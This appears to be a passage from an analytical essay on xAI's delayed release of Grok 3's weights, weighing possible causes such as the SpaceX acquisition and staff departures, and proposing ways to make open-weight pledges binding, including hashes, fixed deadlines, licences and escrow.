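The evidence for this is suggestive. In *Grok 4* (2025), xAI says it greatly increased pre-training for Grok 3. For Grok 4, it says it greatly increased reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns rewards for right answers, but it describes no new pre-training run. At the launch, xAI showed a chart with equal amounts of pre-training for the two models, though Interconnects warned against reading the chart precisely, since its vertical axis had no labels. xAI also charged developers the same for both models: $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

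In November 2025 Musk told the investor Ron Baron that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with 3 trillion weights. He could have meant one base model or two of the same size. A shared base model seems more likely than not, but xAI's announcement does not confirm it. The article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives Grok 4 1.7 trillion weights and lists its architecture and training methods as undisclosed. Musk's figure is probably more accurate, because he ran the company.

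Even if Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base model, Grok 3's weights would not give anyone Grok 4. xAI trained Grok 4 on a 200,000-GPU cluster, with more than ten times the computing power it had previously used for reinforcement learning. A competitor that could repeat that training could probably train a good base model of its own.

The dates don't fit this explanation very well either. Musk made the promise in August 2025, six weeks after Grok 4 launched, when he presumably knew how xAI had made it. By late May 2026 the Grok in everyday use was a much smaller model with 0.5 trillion weights, according to Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*, so xAI had less and less reason to hide the older design. A shared base might explain why xAI published nothing in February, but it is a poor reason for still withholding the weights in December.

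Musk may have expected Grok 5 to replace Grok 4 within the six months, which would have made Grok 3's design obsolete by the time xAI published it. But SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that the flagship xAI launched on 12 August 2026 was only Grok 4.6. A holdup with Grok 5 would explain much of the delay in publishing Grok 3, but this is a guess.

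#### SpaceX's takeover and stock listing

SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, three weeks before Grok 3 was due. Musk repeated his promise six days after the takeover, which makes the timing look less suspicious. The deal also left him in charge. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public, states that Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval.

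The planned share sale is a somewhat better explanation. SpaceX filed its prospectus on 20 May, and Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) judged that the company's hoped-for $1.75 trillion valuation depended far more on expected growth than on its existing business. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, SpaceX was asking investors to value it mainly as an AI company. Such a company might not want to be seen giving away a flagship model, and its lawyers might advise against doing anything irreversible before the sale.

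But Grok 3 was already overdue when SpaceX filed, and a model from early 2025 could hardly have mattered much to a valuation of that size. Morningstar also points out that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, and argues that a direct competitor would not rent those servers if Grok were what protected SpaceX's business. In July xAI published all the code of Grok Build, so the new owner had not ended open releases.

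#### Missed dates and departing staff

The delay may have more mundane causes. Machine Heart reports that xAI has been disbanded as a separate organisation and that many of its founding members have left. To publish a model, somebody has to choose the version, write code that runs it outside the company's own systems and get the licence approved. A company in the middle of a merger could easily neglect this work.

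Musk also tends to miss the dates he gives. In late May 2026 he expected the model that became Grok 4.5 to reach the public in two to three weeks. It came out on 8 July, about six weeks after that estimate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

xAI may also have concluded that hardly anyone would use Grok 3. If Musk's figure of 3 trillion weights is right, very few people have the hardware to run it.

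Musk had a good reason to publish the weights before he testified on 30 April, since a release would have given him a better answer in court than "No, but it will." He didn't, which suggests that there was an obstacle or that the release was a very low priority. Low priority seems the more likely explanation for most of the delay, because the possible obstacles have shrunk since February and the weights are still unpublished.

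#### A newer promise

Musk has since made another promise. Machine Heart reports that xAI plans to open-source the 0.5-trillion-weight model by the end of 2026, a deadline that had not yet passed in early December. xAI calls this model v8-small, and outside testers knew it as Grok 4.2. Musk said its training data had serious deficiencies in quality and coverage.

This promise has a firmer deadline than "about 6 months", but it skips Grok 3 and Grok 4, at least for now. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported that v8-small was still answering users on X at the end of June, so its weights would appear within about six months of its replacement. At one byte per weight, they would fit on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. People could do much more with v8-small than with a 3-trillion-weight model from early 2025.

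### What counts as a generation

Musk's original rule was easy to apply while xAI released one numbered model every five or six months, but it has become much harder since June 2026, when he announced monthly models. Grok 4.6 followed Grok 4.5 after five weeks.

xAI could define a generation in at least three ways, which give very different dates.

| A generation ends with | Grok 3's weights due | Grok 4.5's weights due |
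|---|---|---|
| The next numbered model, including half-steps | July 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| The next whole number | July 2025 | When Grok 5 launches |
| A new base model | By late May 2026, if Grok 4 shares Grok 3's base | When xAI replaces V9, the base model of Grok 4.5 |

Each definition has a weakness. If every numbered model counts as a successor, xAI would have had to release Grok 4.5's weights after five weeks on sale, which defeats the commercial purpose of waiting. If only whole numbers count, the marketing department can control the release date by calling the next model 4.7 instead of 5. Counting base models best protects a design that is still in use, but outsiders often can't tell when the base has changed, and they still aren't sure whether Grok 3 and Grok 4 share one.

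A developer could add a time limit to any of these rules, for example by publishing a model when its successor launches or eighteen months after its own launch, whichever comes first. The definition of a generation would then matter much less, because the developer would have to publish within eighteen months however it defined one.

### What would make a pledge bind

A promise posted on X gives no particular person a right to the weights. SpaceX's shareholders would also struggle to enforce it. Under the bylaws in the company's registration statement, a shareholder or group needs at least 3% of the voting shares to put forward most proposals. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, that stake would be worth about $52 billion, and Musk could still vote the proposal down.

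A developer could start to make a pledge firmer by identifying the exact version it covers. Nobody outside xAI can be sure which version of Grok 2 the company published. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights at launch. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them. People could later check that the published model was the one the company had sold, and the hash would reveal nothing about the weights in the meantime.

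The developer could also set a deadline. A company that promises release in "about 6 months" can be a little late without clearly breaking its word, and the wait can stretch to nine months. Baidu named a specific date, 30 June, so any delay would have clearly broken its promise.

#### A licence that converts by itself

The Business Source License can convert to an open-source licence automatically because people already have the code and need only permission to use it freely. A closed model's weights are on the developer's own computers, so a change of licence wouldn't give people access unless the developer also released the weights.

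Instead of waiting, a developer could publish the weights at launch under a licence that restricts commercial use for a year. This might protect the income it earns from law-abiding companies, but it would give up the safety benefit of a delay, because people who want to misuse a model would ignore the licence. Such a licence would be more useful after a delayed release. For instance, xAI could promise to replace Grok 2's revocable licence with Apache 2.0 on a fixed date.

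#### Someone else holding the weights

Software companies sometimes place their source code in escrow with an independent agent, who gives it to customers if the company goes out of business or stops maintaining the product. A developer could deposit a flagship model's weights in the same way, with instructions to publish them on a fixed date. The agent could then publish them even if the developer had lost interest, changed owners or closed.

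Anthropic's promise to keep old weights lacks this protection. The promise lasts only for the lifetime of the company, so it could lapse just when someone else needed to take over the archive. A company can lose its independence quickly, as xAI did when it became part of SpaceX less than three years after its founding.

Escrow creates another copy that could be stolen. To reduce this risk, the developer could encrypt the deposit and divide the key among, say, five institutions, so that any three could unlock it together. Escrow would still need a contract giving someone the right to insist on publication, as KDE's foundation had with Qt.

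A developer would also need a way to stop the release if the model turned out to be dangerous. An escrow agent that had to publish regardless would be worse than Musk's loose promise, which at least lets xAI hold back. But if the developer alone decides what is dangerous, it can use safety as an excuse to withhold any model it likes. An outside tester such as AISI could make that decision, using a threshold set in advance and testing a version trained to be harmful.

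Few developers will accept such terms unless they get something in return. Qt's owners did, because a guarantee against losing access made Qt safer for others to build on. A company that wants hospitals or governments to depend on its model for ten years might accept them for the same reason. Musk has much less reason to do so for Grok 3, because xAI has already sold access to it without that guarantee.
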